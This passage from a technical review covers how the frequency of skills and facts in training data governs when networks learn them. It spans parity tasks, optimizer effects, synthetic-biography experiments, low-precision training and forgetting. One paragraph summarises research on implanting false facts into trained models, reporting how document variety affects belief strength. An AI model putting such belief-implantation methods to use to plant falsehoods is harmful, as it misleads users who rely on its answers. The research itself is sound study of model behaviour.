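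Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and three relevant bits per subtask, with alpha = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000. They used Adam to train networks with one hidden layer on batches of 20,000 examples, so a typical batch had almost 7,000 examples of the most common subtask and one of the rarest.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common subtasks, and the average loss fell smoothly. Michaud and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the size of the training set or the network. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because the random starting parameters influence which subtasks a small network learns.

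The number of subtasks learned grew with the size of the training set about as fast as the theory predicts, but learning time depended less on frequency than predicted. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits. The time to reach this point was proportional to p^−0.81 instead of the predicted 1/p, so a subtask that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long.

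### Predicting the later skills from the first

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, simplified the network until they could solve its equations. Their model starts with a correct parity function for every subtask and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength of skill k is the product of two parameters, which stand for the two layers of a network. Under plain gradient descent, the strength R grows from a small starting value r towards its target S:

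R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/r − 1) e^(−2ηpST))

Here η is the step size and T is the number of steps. Since p and T appear only as a product, the tenfold rule holds exactly. A skill that is ten times rarer has the same learning curve, stretched tenfold in time.

Multiplying two parameters also makes learning abrupt. The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so both change slowly while they are small and speed up as they grow. But in a single-layer model, every skill starts improving immediately and the rarer ones improve more slowly, as Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*.

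Suppose r is a thousandth of S. By the formula, a skill then takes 2.5 times as long to reach 95% of its full strength as to reach 5%. A skill that is 2.5 times rarer therefore reaches 5% just as the more common one reaches 95%. The rare skill seems to depend on the common one, although the skills in this model have no effect on each other.

A real network also has to discover which bits matter. Nam and colleagues assumed that this slows learning by a constant factor. They trained a network on a single subtask and found that a factor of 22 fitted its learning curve. They then used that factor to predict the curves for a network trained on five subtasks with alpha = 0.6, which made the first subtask about 13 times as common as the fifth. The model gave good predictions of when each skill would appear, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each one, because several hidden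 neurons contribute to each parity and some of them develop late.

This is strong evidence for the tenfold rule in this setting, because the prediction used nothing from the five-subtask run except the frequencies. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five subtasks, and the time each subtask took to reach 5% of its full strength was again proportional to 1/p.

### Ten times rarer, but only twice as long

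Nam and colleagues trained the five-subtask network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), plain gradient descent on random batches. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a small network on two independent parity tasks with frequencies 1 and 0.1. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, and it began to improve quickly only after the network had learned the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

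To study the cause, Liu and colleagues replaced the network with their Geometry model, which has 1,000 parameters and represents each skill as a direction in parameter space. A skill's level, s, is how far the parameters have moved in its direction, and the loss is the sum of p(1 − s)² over all skills. They gave the model two skills with perpendicular directions and tried three optimizers.

Under plain gradient descent, the rare skill's learning time was roughly proportional to 1/p. Sign descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, moving every parameter up or down by the same fixed amount. With sign descent, the rare skill took about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it was. With Adam, the delay grew as the skill became rarer, but more slowly than 1/p.

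The factor of two arises because sign descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient. If the common skill contributes +0.9 to a parameter's gradient and the rare skill contributes −0.1, the sum is +0.8, and the parameter moves as if the rare skill did not exist. Almost every parameter does the same while the common skill's gradient is much larger. Once the common skill is nearly learned, its contribution might be +0.01, and the sum becomes −0.09. Nearly all parameters now move in the direction that helps the rare skill, in steps as large as before. The rare skill therefore takes about as long to learn as the common one did, so learning both takes about twice as long as learning the common one.

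Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If both averages include only the current step, the result is always plus or minus one, and Adam becomes sign descent. With the usual settings, the averages cover many steps, and a parameter moves more slowly if its gradient is noisy relative to the gradient's average.

*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) works out the effect of this noise in a simple linear model. If a symbol appears in a fraction p of the examples, its average gradient is proportional to p, but the noise is proportional to the square root of p. Adam's speed is then proportional to the square root of p, so a symbol that is ten times rarer takes about three times as long to learn. This may help explain why Adam falls between the other two optimizers, but the predicted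 delay doesn't exactly match the twofold delay with two tasks or the 6.5-fold delay with 500.

### The Resource and Domino models

Liu and colleagues condensed the Geometry model into a single equation, which they call the Resource model. Let u_i be the unlearned part of skill i, which starts at 1:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀)

The numerator contains the size of the skill's gradient, p_i u_i, as in plain gradient descent. The denominator adds up the gradients of all the skills, so each skill gets a share of a limited total rate of learning, η, in proportion to its gradient. N₀ represents wasted movement, for example on noise.

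If we divide both sides by p_i u_i, the right-hand side is the same for every skill. This means that ln(u_i)/p_i is also the same for every skill at any given time, so

u_i = C^(p_i)

where C starts at 1 and falls towards 0 during training. Suppose that two skills have frequencies 1 and 0.1. When 10% of the common skill is still unlearned, 79% of the rare one is too, whatever the value of N₀. Plain gradient descent follows the same rule, with C = e^(−ct). In this model, the optimizer can change how quickly C falls, and therefore when each skill is learned, but it can't change the order.

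With n skills, the time to reach a given value of C is

t = (n − Σ_j C^(p_j) − N₀ ln C) / η

For the skills with frequencies 1 and 0.1, this gives the following times until 90% of each skill is learned, in units of 1/η:

| Waste, N₀ | Common skill | Rare skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 24.9 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 232 | 9.6 |

The ratio is close to the twofold delay in the parity experiment when there is no waste, and follows the tenfold rule when there is a lot. Liu and colleagues fitted N₀ to the Geometry model and found that it was larger for noisier gradients, smaller batches and higher learning rates. The delay for a rare skill may therefore depend on ordinary training settings as well as the type of optimizer.

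The Domino model is a limiting case with no waste, in which each skill is far more common than the next. All learning goes to the most common skill until it is finished, then to the second most common, and so on. Each skill takes the same time t₀, so the n-th is finished at time n × t₀. A skill's frequency affects when it is learned only by determining its rank.

This helps reconcile the twofold delay with two tasks and the 6.5-fold delay with 500. With two tasks, the rare skill is learned second, so it takes twice as long. With 500 subtasks and alpha = 0.4, a subtask that is ten times rarer has a rank about five times as high. The measured delay falls between the roughly fivefold delay that the Domino model predicts and the tenfold delay that the tenfold rule predicts. The comparison is rough because neighbouring subtasks in that experiment had similar frequencies, while the Domino model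 assumes large gaps. In the Geometry model too, Liu and colleagues saw a clear Domino effect only for steep frequency distributions and the first few skills.

### Scaling exponents in the two models

The quantization and Domino models also predict different scaling laws, because they differ in how many skills a network learns in a given number of steps. In the quantization model, the number of skills grows as the number of steps to the power 1/(alpha+1), while in the Domino model it is proportional to the number of steps.

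| | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for steps | Steps, alpha = 0.4 | Steps, alpha = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | alpha | alpha/(alpha+1) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Domino model | alpha | alpha | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues measured both exponents on multitask sparse parity with 500 subtasks, using four settings of Adam's running averages. The exponents tended to fall between alpha/(alpha+1) and alpha for the settings that performed best. The results for parameters also depended on the optimizer, which neither model predicts.

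Michaud and colleagues earlier measured an exponent of 0.45 for steps with alpha = 0.4, which is higher than either prediction. They attribute the gap from 0.29 to rare subtasks being learned faster. However, if learning times are proportional to p^−0.81, the derivation gives only about 0.35. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the list ends at 500 subtasks. The theory assumes infinitely many rarer skills that keep the loss up, and without them the curve becomes steeper towards the end.

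The Domino model's equal exponents fit the Chinchilla language models better. Liu and colleagues cite a replication of the Chinchilla fit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), which gave exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.37 for data. But both models fail when frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly (alpha = 0), because every exponent they predict is then zero, so the loss should not fall as a power law.

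The Geometry model does better here. When Liu and colleagues gave it more skills than parameters, so that the skills' directions had to overlap, its exponent for parameters was about 0.34 under Zipf's law. This is close to Chinchilla's, but one matching number is weak evidence, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that their models fully describe how language models scale.

### Rare words under gradient descent and sign descent

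The optimizer has a similar effect on how language models learn words. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on Wikipedia text. They sorted the words by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. The loss on the groups of rare words hardly fell when they trained the model with SGD, but the loss on every group fell with Adam.

Rare words might simply be harder to predict, so the researchers also tested images, where they could control the frequencies. They started with ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. They made the new classes by copying existing images and adding a barcode in a corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. Each step used the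 whole dataset, so the difference can't be explained by small batches often missing the rare classes.

A larger step size doesn't solve SGD's problem with rare classes. The step has to be small enough to keep learning stable for the most common class, which makes it far too small for the rare ones. Giving rare words more weight in the loss did help SGD.

Kunstner and colleagues also proved how the loss falls in a very simple model, in which all examples of a class are identical and each class has its own input. Under gradient descent, the loss on a class falls as 1/(pt), so the tenfold rule holds, whereas under sign descent it falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on p. They call this setting "oversimplified" and say that it favours sign descent.

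Whether skills share parameters explains the apparent conflict between this result and the Domino effect, in which sign descent learns skills one after another. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this using a loss with four terms, weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Sign descent reduced all four terms at the same pace when each depended on its own parameter, but one after another when every term depended on all four parameters. Skills in a real network probably share many parameters, which would make the second case more realistic.

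Kunstner and Bach calculated how many steps training takes in total when word frequencies follow Zipf's law. In their model, which predicts the next word from the current one, the number of steps is almost proportional to the size of the vocabulary for gradient descent, and proportional to its square root for sign descent. By their formulas, removing 90% of the excess loss with a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 5,700 steps of gradient descent or 210 of sign descent. The predicted curves were close to those measured on web text.

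The advantage of sign descent disappears if frequencies fall faster than in Zipf's law. The common words then account for most of the loss, so gradient descent can reach a given relative error in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the vocabulary. Sign descent still needs more steps for a larger vocabulary.

Muon, a newer optimizer, can remove the effect of frequency even when the skills share parameters. It splits the gradient of a whole parameter matrix into perpendicular directions and makes them equally large. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simple model that stores facts such as the capital of France. Under gradient descent, the loss on each fact falls as 1/(pt), where p is the fact's frequency and t is training time. They proved that under a simplified version of Muon, the loss falls at nearly the same exponential rate for every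 fact, common or rare. Sign descent can match this only if each fact has its own parameters.

The proof assumes that the model has enough dimensions to give every fact its own perpendicular direction, but language models have to store many more facts than they have dimensions. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) also finds that a simple model learns facts evenly when trained with Muon, but can learn them unevenly when trained with Adam if their representations overlap.

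These results qualify the claim that frequency determines the order in which skills are learned. In idealized cases, the right optimizer can make a network learn common and rare skills at the same time. But neither Muon nor sign descent led networks to learn the rare skills first.

### Proofs of sequential learning

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that plain SGD can teach a network many skills one at a time. They trained a two-layer network to imitate a weighted sum of many functions, each depending on a different direction in the input. If the k-th function has a weight proportional to k^−β, the network learns its direction at a time roughly proportional to k^β, the inverse of the weight. The network makes almost no progress on that direction until shortly before that time, and has almost finished learning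 it shortly afterwards. The total loss still falls smoothly, as a power law.

Every input in this proof involves all the functions, so the weights are not frequencies. There is still reason to expect similar behaviour, because a function with a small weight and a skill with a low frequency both produce a small gradient.

Learning times also depend on the random initialization, which leaves some neurons pointing closer to a useful direction than others. In the simplest case the proof covers, doubling this initial overlap makes the network learn the direction in a quarter of the time. A direction with half the weight of another could therefore be learned first, though large differences in weight usually matter more than differences in initial overlap.

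Learning is less orderly when skills interfere. *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) analyses the training of a single memory matrix. Unequal token frequencies and overlapping representations made learning oscillate before it settled. Larger steps sped up learning but made the oscillations stronger and could cause temporary spikes in the loss. If a skill improves, gets worse and improves again, the first time it crosses a threshold may be a poor measure of when the network learned it.

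### Independent skills of equal difficulty

In these artificial tasks, networks generally learn common skills before rare ones, but how much later they learn the rare ones depends heavily on the optimizer. The tasks are well suited to measuring the effect of frequency because the skills differ in little else. Every subtask in multitask sparse parity is the parity of three bits out of 100, and learning one subtask doesn't help with another. The input also includes control bits that indicate which skill is needed, while ordinary text has no such labels.

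For the same reason, the tasks can't show how much frequency matters compared with difficulty. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, and about 24 times as many ways to choose four. If some subtasks used four bits, the network would probably take much longer to learn them, and it could easily learn a common four-bit subtask after a rare three-bit one.

Some newer artificial tasks have skills that build on each other. Minniti and colleagues combine the parities of small groups of bits in several layers, using NAND, an operation that gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. They chose NAND because moving a parity to a different layer generally changes the answer, so the network can't replace the whole structure with one large parity.

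Liu and colleagues found that dependence between skills can also produce a Domino effect, even when the skills are equally frequent. So if a language model learns one skill right after another, we can't tell from that alone whether the second was rarer or depended on the first.

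## How many exposures a fact needs

Parity tasks show how learning time depends on frequency, but they involve no language. Researchers run similar experiments on language models by inventing facts, inserting them into the training text a known number of times, and testing whether the model has learned them. Because the invented facts appear nowhere else, researchers don't have to estimate their frequency by searching a corpus.

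The number of exposures a fact needs varies widely between experiments. In some, a model learns half the facts from about ten exposures, while in others its accuracy keeps rising until about 1,000.

### Synthetic biographies and knowledge capacity

Most of these experiments use biographies of fictional people. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) gave each person a random name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program turns the attributes into a six-sentence biography, picking one of 50 templates for each sentence and shuffling the sentences, so the training data can describe the same person 1,000 times without repeating a text. Each biography counts as one exposure to every fact in it.

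The attributes are independent, except that the employer determines the city of work. A model can't infer someone's university from their birthplace, so it has to store both. Allen-Zhu and Li can therefore measure knowledge in bits. Specifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and specifying everything about one person except the name takes 47.6 bits. If a model assigns the correct answer a probability below 1, they subtract the remaining surprisal.

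In one study, researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the models could store about 2 bits of information per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they could store about 1 bit per parameter.

These figures describe models filled to capacity, so they don't mean that a fact needs 1,000 exposures. By Allen-Zhu and Li's formula, the names and attributes of a million people contain about 55 million bits. A model with about 30 million parameters can learn nearly all of this with 1,000 exposures, and a model about twice as large can do so with 100. A larger model can therefore make up for fewer exposures, at least within this range.

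Architecture also matters when exposures are few. At 100 exposures, an updated GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much knowledge as models built like Llama or Mistral, but at 1,000 exposures the difference almost disappeared.

### The plateau before a model learns individual facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies to follow learning during training. Their standard model had 44 million parameters. For each person, they reserved some sentence templates for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by remembering a sentence word for word.

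Learning had three phases. The model first learned the overall distribution of answers, for example which cities can complete a sentence about a birthplace. Its loss then stayed flat at the lowest level possible using this distribution without information about any individual. Finally, it began to connect people with their attributes.

Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of people from 4,000 to 256,000, and the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion. If the batch size is fixed, doubling the number of people halves how often the model reads about each one, so the plateau ended after a roughly constant number of exposures per person. This may be because a model needs to read several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the answers depend on the name.

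The model also has to learn how to look facts up. A transformer uses attention to carry information from earlier tokens to the point where it makes a prediction. To recall a person's birthplace, it has to carry information from the person's name. Until it learns to do this, errors in the predicted birthplace only weakly correct what the model stores about the name.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this by restarting training with attention patterns taken from another copy of the model. When the copy had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training made learning slower than untrained patterns did, probably because at that stage the model attends to words such as "born" and neglects the name.

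This conflicts with the quantization model's assumption that quanta are independent. Every biographical fact relies on the same lookup mechanism, so a model that develops it by training on people who appear often in the data can then use it for people who appear rarely.

To test whether people who appear often help in this way, Zucchet and colleagues made some people more frequent than others in the training data. In the notation used for skills, alpha = −1 means equal frequencies and alpha = 0 means Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest when alpha was between −0.4 and −0.2, which is somewhat flatter than Zipf's law. It was longer with steeper distributions, which they attribute to overfitting on the few most common people.

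Making some people more common in the training data shortens the plateau but slows learning about rare people, who get fewer exposures. The best distribution was more uneven when there were more people or fewer training steps.

A schedule can avoid some of this trade-off by starting with a subset of the people and adding the rest later. With 128,000 people and an average of 16 exposures each, the best such schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues also tested leaving some people out entirely. A model trained on 83,000 people, with about 25 exposures each, knew 97.7% of the facts about them, which would be 63% of the facts about all 128,000.

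In another run, 8,000 of the 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. The batch size and number of steps imply about 89 exposures for each of the 8,000 and 11 for each of the others. The model answered correctly about the 8,000 and got about half the facts right for the others.

The value of an exposure may also depend on when it occurs. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the final model retains nothing from training data from before the plateau ends. If so, ten exposures late in training could teach a fact that ten early exposures would not.

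### People seen between 1 and 256 times

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) varied the number of exposures within a single training run. They divided fictional people evenly into nine groups, where each person in the first group had 1 biography, each in the second had 2, each in the third had 4, and so on up to 256. Names and attributes were random, so the groups differed only in frequency. Each person's biographies appeared at random points throughout training.

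After training, Lu and Zhang tested the model on facts about 200 people from each group. They gave it the start of a sentence from its training data, such as a name followed by "was born in", and counted the fact as recalled if the model's top prediction was the first token of the right answer. Plotting the share of facts recalled against the number of exposures gives a recall curve.

Two experiments used the same architecture, with roughly 40 million parameters, but different training text. When the text consisted only of biographies, recall averaged about half across the four groups of facts seen one to eight times. In the other experiment, biographies of 20,000 people made up 7.2% of a billion tokens, and the rest was educational web text. This model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, and its recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

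Recall rose from 20% to 80% over a tenfold range of exposures, even though the facts had the same simple form. The quantization model, in which every skill needs the same number of examples, τ, predicts a sharper rise. If τ were 30, recall would jump from zero to 100% between the groups seen 16 and 32 times. Frequency can therefore predict fairly well which of two facts a model knows if one is 30 times as common as the other, but if one is only twice as common, the model will quite often know only the rarer fact.

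### The exposure multiplier

Lu and Zhang tested whether less precise arithmetic makes rare facts harder to learn. Developers commonly train language models with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses 4 bits for each number in the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. This makes training cheaper but introduces large rounding errors. Lu and Zhang simulated 4-bit training and compared it with 16-bit training on the same text in the same order.

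For each recall level from 20% to 80%, in steps of ten points, they found how many exposures each model needed to reach it. They then divided the 4-bit number by the 16-bit number. The exposure multiplier, m, is the geometric mean of these ratios:

log m = average over recall levels of log(exposures needed with 4 bits / exposures needed with 16 bits)

For example, if the 16-bit model reaches 50% recall at 30 exposures and the 4-bit model reaches it at 45, the ratio at that recall level is 1.5. If the ratio is the same at every level, the two recall curves have the same shape when exposures are plotted on a logarithmic scale, with the 4-bit curve further to the right.

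| Comparison of 4-bit with 16-bit training | Biographies only | Biographies in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
| Exposure multiplier | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| 95% interval for the multiplier | 1.16 to 1.50 | 1.35 to 1.71 |
| Multiplier with both models tested in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.26 | 1.30 |

The last row shows that rounding during the test caused some of the difference, but most of it remained without that rounding. The multiplier was also fairly steady across recall levels. In web text it was 1.44 at 30% recall, 1.52 at 50% and 1.48 at 70%.

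The comparison also shows that the models learned common facts before rare ones. In training on biographies alone, the 4-bit model first fell behind on facts seen 256 times, about a fifth of the way through. The gap then moved to rarer facts, and by the end it was largest for those seen two to four times. A delay makes the biggest difference to recall where recall is rising fastest, so the gap shows which facts the models were learning at each point.

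#### Why the average loss hides the difference

Validation loss is the average loss on text kept out of training. In the biographies-only setting, people appear in this text in the same proportions as in training. The group seen 256 times therefore supplies 256 of every 511 biographies, or about half, while the groups seen one, two and four times together supply 7 of every 511, or 1.4%.

For facts seen one to four times, 4-bit training raised the loss on the answers by 0.67 to 0.85 nats (units of surprisal based on the natural logarithm), which roughly halves the probability the model typically gives to the right answer. For facts seen 32 times or more, the loss rose by at most 0.07 nats, because both models had already learned them. The average increase was 0.32 nats when all facts were weighted equally, but 0.04 nats when they were weighted by frequency. The overall loss rose by 0.5%, because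 it also includes words that recur in every biography, such as "was born in".

In the web-text setting, the validation text contained no biographies, so the validation loss couldn't directly measure how well the model knew them.

Lu and Zhang also compared the 4-bit model with an earlier 16-bit checkpoint that had the same validation loss. The multiplier was 1.25 for biographies only and 1.22 in web text. When they tested both models in 16-bit arithmetic, the web-text figure fell to 1.11, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.26. The evidence that models with equal loss can differ in knowledge is therefore stronger for the biographies-only setting. But the web-text comparison may understate the effect, because the earlier 16-bit checkpoint had not completed the final stage of training, in which the step size falls to zero.

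#### Noise in the gradient

Rounding errors act partly as random noise in the gradient. When Lu and Zhang rounded only the calculations that produce the gradient, the multiplier was 1.13, although validation loss rose by just 0.1%. Adding random noise of the same size and pattern to 16-bit training gave a multiplier of 1.11.

Rounding noise slows learning under Adam because the optimizer takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy and because more of each step is random. If the rounding noise for every parameter were as strong as the ordinary variation between batches, the smaller steps alone would make each exposure count for 1/√2, or 71%, of a normal one.

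Lu and Zhang separated the effects of smaller steps and randomness in an experiment with twice the usual noise. The penalty from smaller steps faded during training, while randomness accounted for about two thirds of the total penalty at the end. Raising the learning rate didn't remove the penalty. Full 4-bit training also introduces systematic errors, so random noise may explain only part of its multiplier.

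Of the other formats, an 8-bit one multiplied the number of exposures needed by 1.11, and a coarser 4-bit one multiplied it by 1.61. Nvidia's published method for improving 4-bit training, adapted to these small models, removed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the increase in exposures, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The largest model in these experiments had 97 million parameters, and no run used more than a billion tokens. Lu and Zhang leave open whether the multiplier grows or shrinks in models of commercial size.

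### Fictive facts in varied text

Real facts appear in more varied text than biographies, which follow a rigid format. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts about products, companies, podcasts and other things, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". A language model wrote 200 to 300 short passages for each fact, in styles ranging from news items to forum replies, and some passages only implied the fact. Gaber and colleagues mixed these passages into web text and trained models with 360 million parameters on the mixture. They tested each fact with five multiple-choice questions, each with four options and worded in a way the models had not seen in training.

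Accuracy in English rose from 34% with no exposures to 96%. The rise was roughly logarithmic, steep up to about 300 exposures and nearly flat by about 1,000. If it had been exactly logarithmic between 1 and 1,000 exposures, each doubling would have added about six percentage points, and half the gain would have come by about 30 exposures. Accuracy can't rise much above 96%, so the levelling off doesn't mean that further exposures have no effect.

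Gaber and colleagues designed the study mainly to test whether reading a fact in one language helps a model answer questions about it in another. They trained bilingual models and fitted a regression of accuracy on the number of exposures in each language. In a model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language was worth 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question. By this estimate, reading a fact 1,000 times in Arabic helps with an English question about as much as reading it nine times in English. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

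This separation occurs even without differences in grammar or script. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in that each had its own set of tokens. Exposures in one copy gave no measurable benefit in the other. Adding up a fact's mentions across several languages can therefore greatly overstate how much practice a model has had with it.

### Why the thresholds differ

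| Experiment | Parameters | Other text in training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 1–500 million | None | Bits held at full capacity | 1 bit per parameter at 100 exposures, 2 at 1,000 |
| Zucchet and colleagues | 44 million | None | Whole answer, new sentence | About 50% at 11 exposures, 98% at 25 |
| Lu and Zhang | 29 million | None | First token, familiar sentence | About 50% on average for groups seen 1 to 8 times |
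| Lu and Zhang | 43 million | Web text, 93% of tokens | First token, familiar sentence | 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures |
| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million | Web text, nearly all tokens | Four options, new wording | 34% at zero exposures, 96% near 1,000 |

**Model size.** Allen-Zhu and Li's figures come from models filled to capacity. The attributes of 128,000 people in Zucchet and colleagues' data amount to about 7.5 million bits, or 0.17 bits for each of the model's 44 million parameters. A model with this much spare capacity can learn most of its facts from a few dozen exposures. Size also seems to help with naturally occurring facts. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models recalled more of the rare facts but had no consistent advantage on the most frequent ones. Size can't explain all the differences in the table, because Gaber and colleagues' model had about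 eight times as many parameters as Zucchet and colleagues' but needed far more exposures before its accuracy levelled off.

**Competing text.** Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of other text by keeping 100 exposures to each person but filling seven eighths of the training text with biographies of other people, drawn from a population of 100 million. The capacity available for the original people fell by a factor of 20. After 1,000 exposures, it was still lower by a factor of 1.3 than after 100 exposures without the extra text.

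The effect depended on what the other text contained. When the extra biographies repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, capacity did not fall. Competition from new facts therefore seems to matter more than dilution alone, and forgetting between exposures may also contribute.

Competing text probably also explains much of the difference between Lu and Zhang's two settings. But the settings differed in how the text was split into tokens and in training length too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competing text. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* makes a similar point about models that predict numerical data.

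The planted passages in this 2026 study made up 19% of a small training set, compared with something like one in ten million in real training. The model also trained on the set ten times, with no later training to overwrite the passages. Each of these differences makes planted data easier to memorize than in an ordinary training run.

**Variety of phrasing.** When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on a single fixed biography of each person, repeated 1,000 times, it stored slightly less knowledge per parameter than when the wording varied. The model could complete sentences from the biographies, but their earlier work had found that a model trained this way could answer almost no direct questions about the facts, even after further training on questions about other people. *Facts in Stats* (2025) also concludes from earlier experiments that a model must be trained on a fact in several forms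 to recall it flexibly.

Variety matters more when a new fact contradicts what a model already knows. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes attempts to implant false facts in models after their main training. For plausible falsehoods, a small set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large set. For one implausible falsehood, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same number of training steps, reduced a measure of the model's belief from 80% to 50%. Facts about invented people and spices avoid this problem because they don't contradict anything the model already knows.

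Lu and Zhang's test repeats a sentence opening from training, which probably makes recall easier than new wording would. Asking for the whole answer instead of its first token hardly changed their multipliers, but they didn't try paraphrased questions. In *The Cost of Compression* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model made more errors on rephrased questions about planted facts, and this weakness grew with the number of facts.

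A model can sometimes guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. Gaber and colleagues' models scored 34% on facts they had never seen, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a second set of questions, about invented people with common names, the models started at 60% and levelled off at about 87%. Gaber and colleagues suspect that the facts overlapped with those about real people, or that the questions were poor. If the threshold for learning were 60% correct, the models would need many exposures to reach it on the first set but would meet it on the second before any exposure.

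## Whether the count or the share of the data matters

Suppose one fact appears 100 times in a training set of ten billion tokens, and an equally simple fact appears 100 times in a training set of a trillion. If only the count matters, models trained on the two sets will learn the facts equally well. If the share matters, adding unrelated text can stop a model from learning a fact, even though the fact appears just as often. Two experiments from 2025 seem to support opposite answers.

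### Forgetting between exposures

Dilution could matter because models forget. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the original data, mixing in passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 steps apart, either in identical form or paraphrased each time. To track forgetting, the researchers measured the log-probability of the right ending to sentences about each passage after every step.

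The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell partway back, so the gains from repeated exposures added up. Identical repetitions produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last repetition the two were similar. The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model. Late checkpoints gained no more than early ones, so training on more text doesn't seem to help a model learn a new fact from fewer exposures.

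Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Part-way through training, the 7B model lost about 25% of the original gain with each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure. Chang and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that none of the gain would be left after about 100 billion tokens. If a fact's appearances are further apart than this, each gain disappears before the fact appears again, and the model never learns it, however long it trains. They call this limit the learnability threshold.

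A rough calculation shows what this would mean for dilution. With the figures above, the fraction of a gain left after t tokens is

fraction left = 0.25 × log₁₀(100 billion / t)

until it reaches zero. Suppose that the gains from separate exposures simply add up, and that 100 exposures fall at random points in training:

| Training tokens | Average gap between exposures | Gain left at the end, in fresh exposures |
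|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 million | 36 |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 1 |

Spreading the same number of exposures over 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion reduces their total contribution by a factor of about three. This is between a pure count rule, which predicts no reduction, and a pure share rule, which predicts a factor of ten. Beyond 100 billion tokens, only exposures in the last 100 billion still contribute, so the total depends on the fact's share of the data and no longer on its count, as under a pure share rule.

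The main weakness is the figure of 100 billion tokens, which Chang and colleagues extrapolated from measurements of forgetting over about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens. Their estimates for the 7B model ranged from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint and the type of question. They also didn't test whether a model fails to build up knowledge of a fact when the gaps between exposures are very long.

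The threshold also depends on training settings. For passages repeated word for word, cutting the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 lowered the threshold from about 100 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Most of this drop occurred because smaller batches mean 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text. Measured in training steps, the threshold fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. So forgetting seems to depend more on the number of parameter updates than on how much other text the model has trained on.

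### A critical share

Forgetting gradually weakens each exposure, but Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a much sharper effect in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed biographies of fictional people with educational web text and trained models of many sizes, counting a fact as learned if the model produced the whole answer exactly.

A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% of the training tokens or less. Its accuracy began to rise once that share passed 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy rose from almost zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. Model size had an equally abrupt effect, as small models learned almost nothing at a fixed share while slightly larger ones learned most of the facts.

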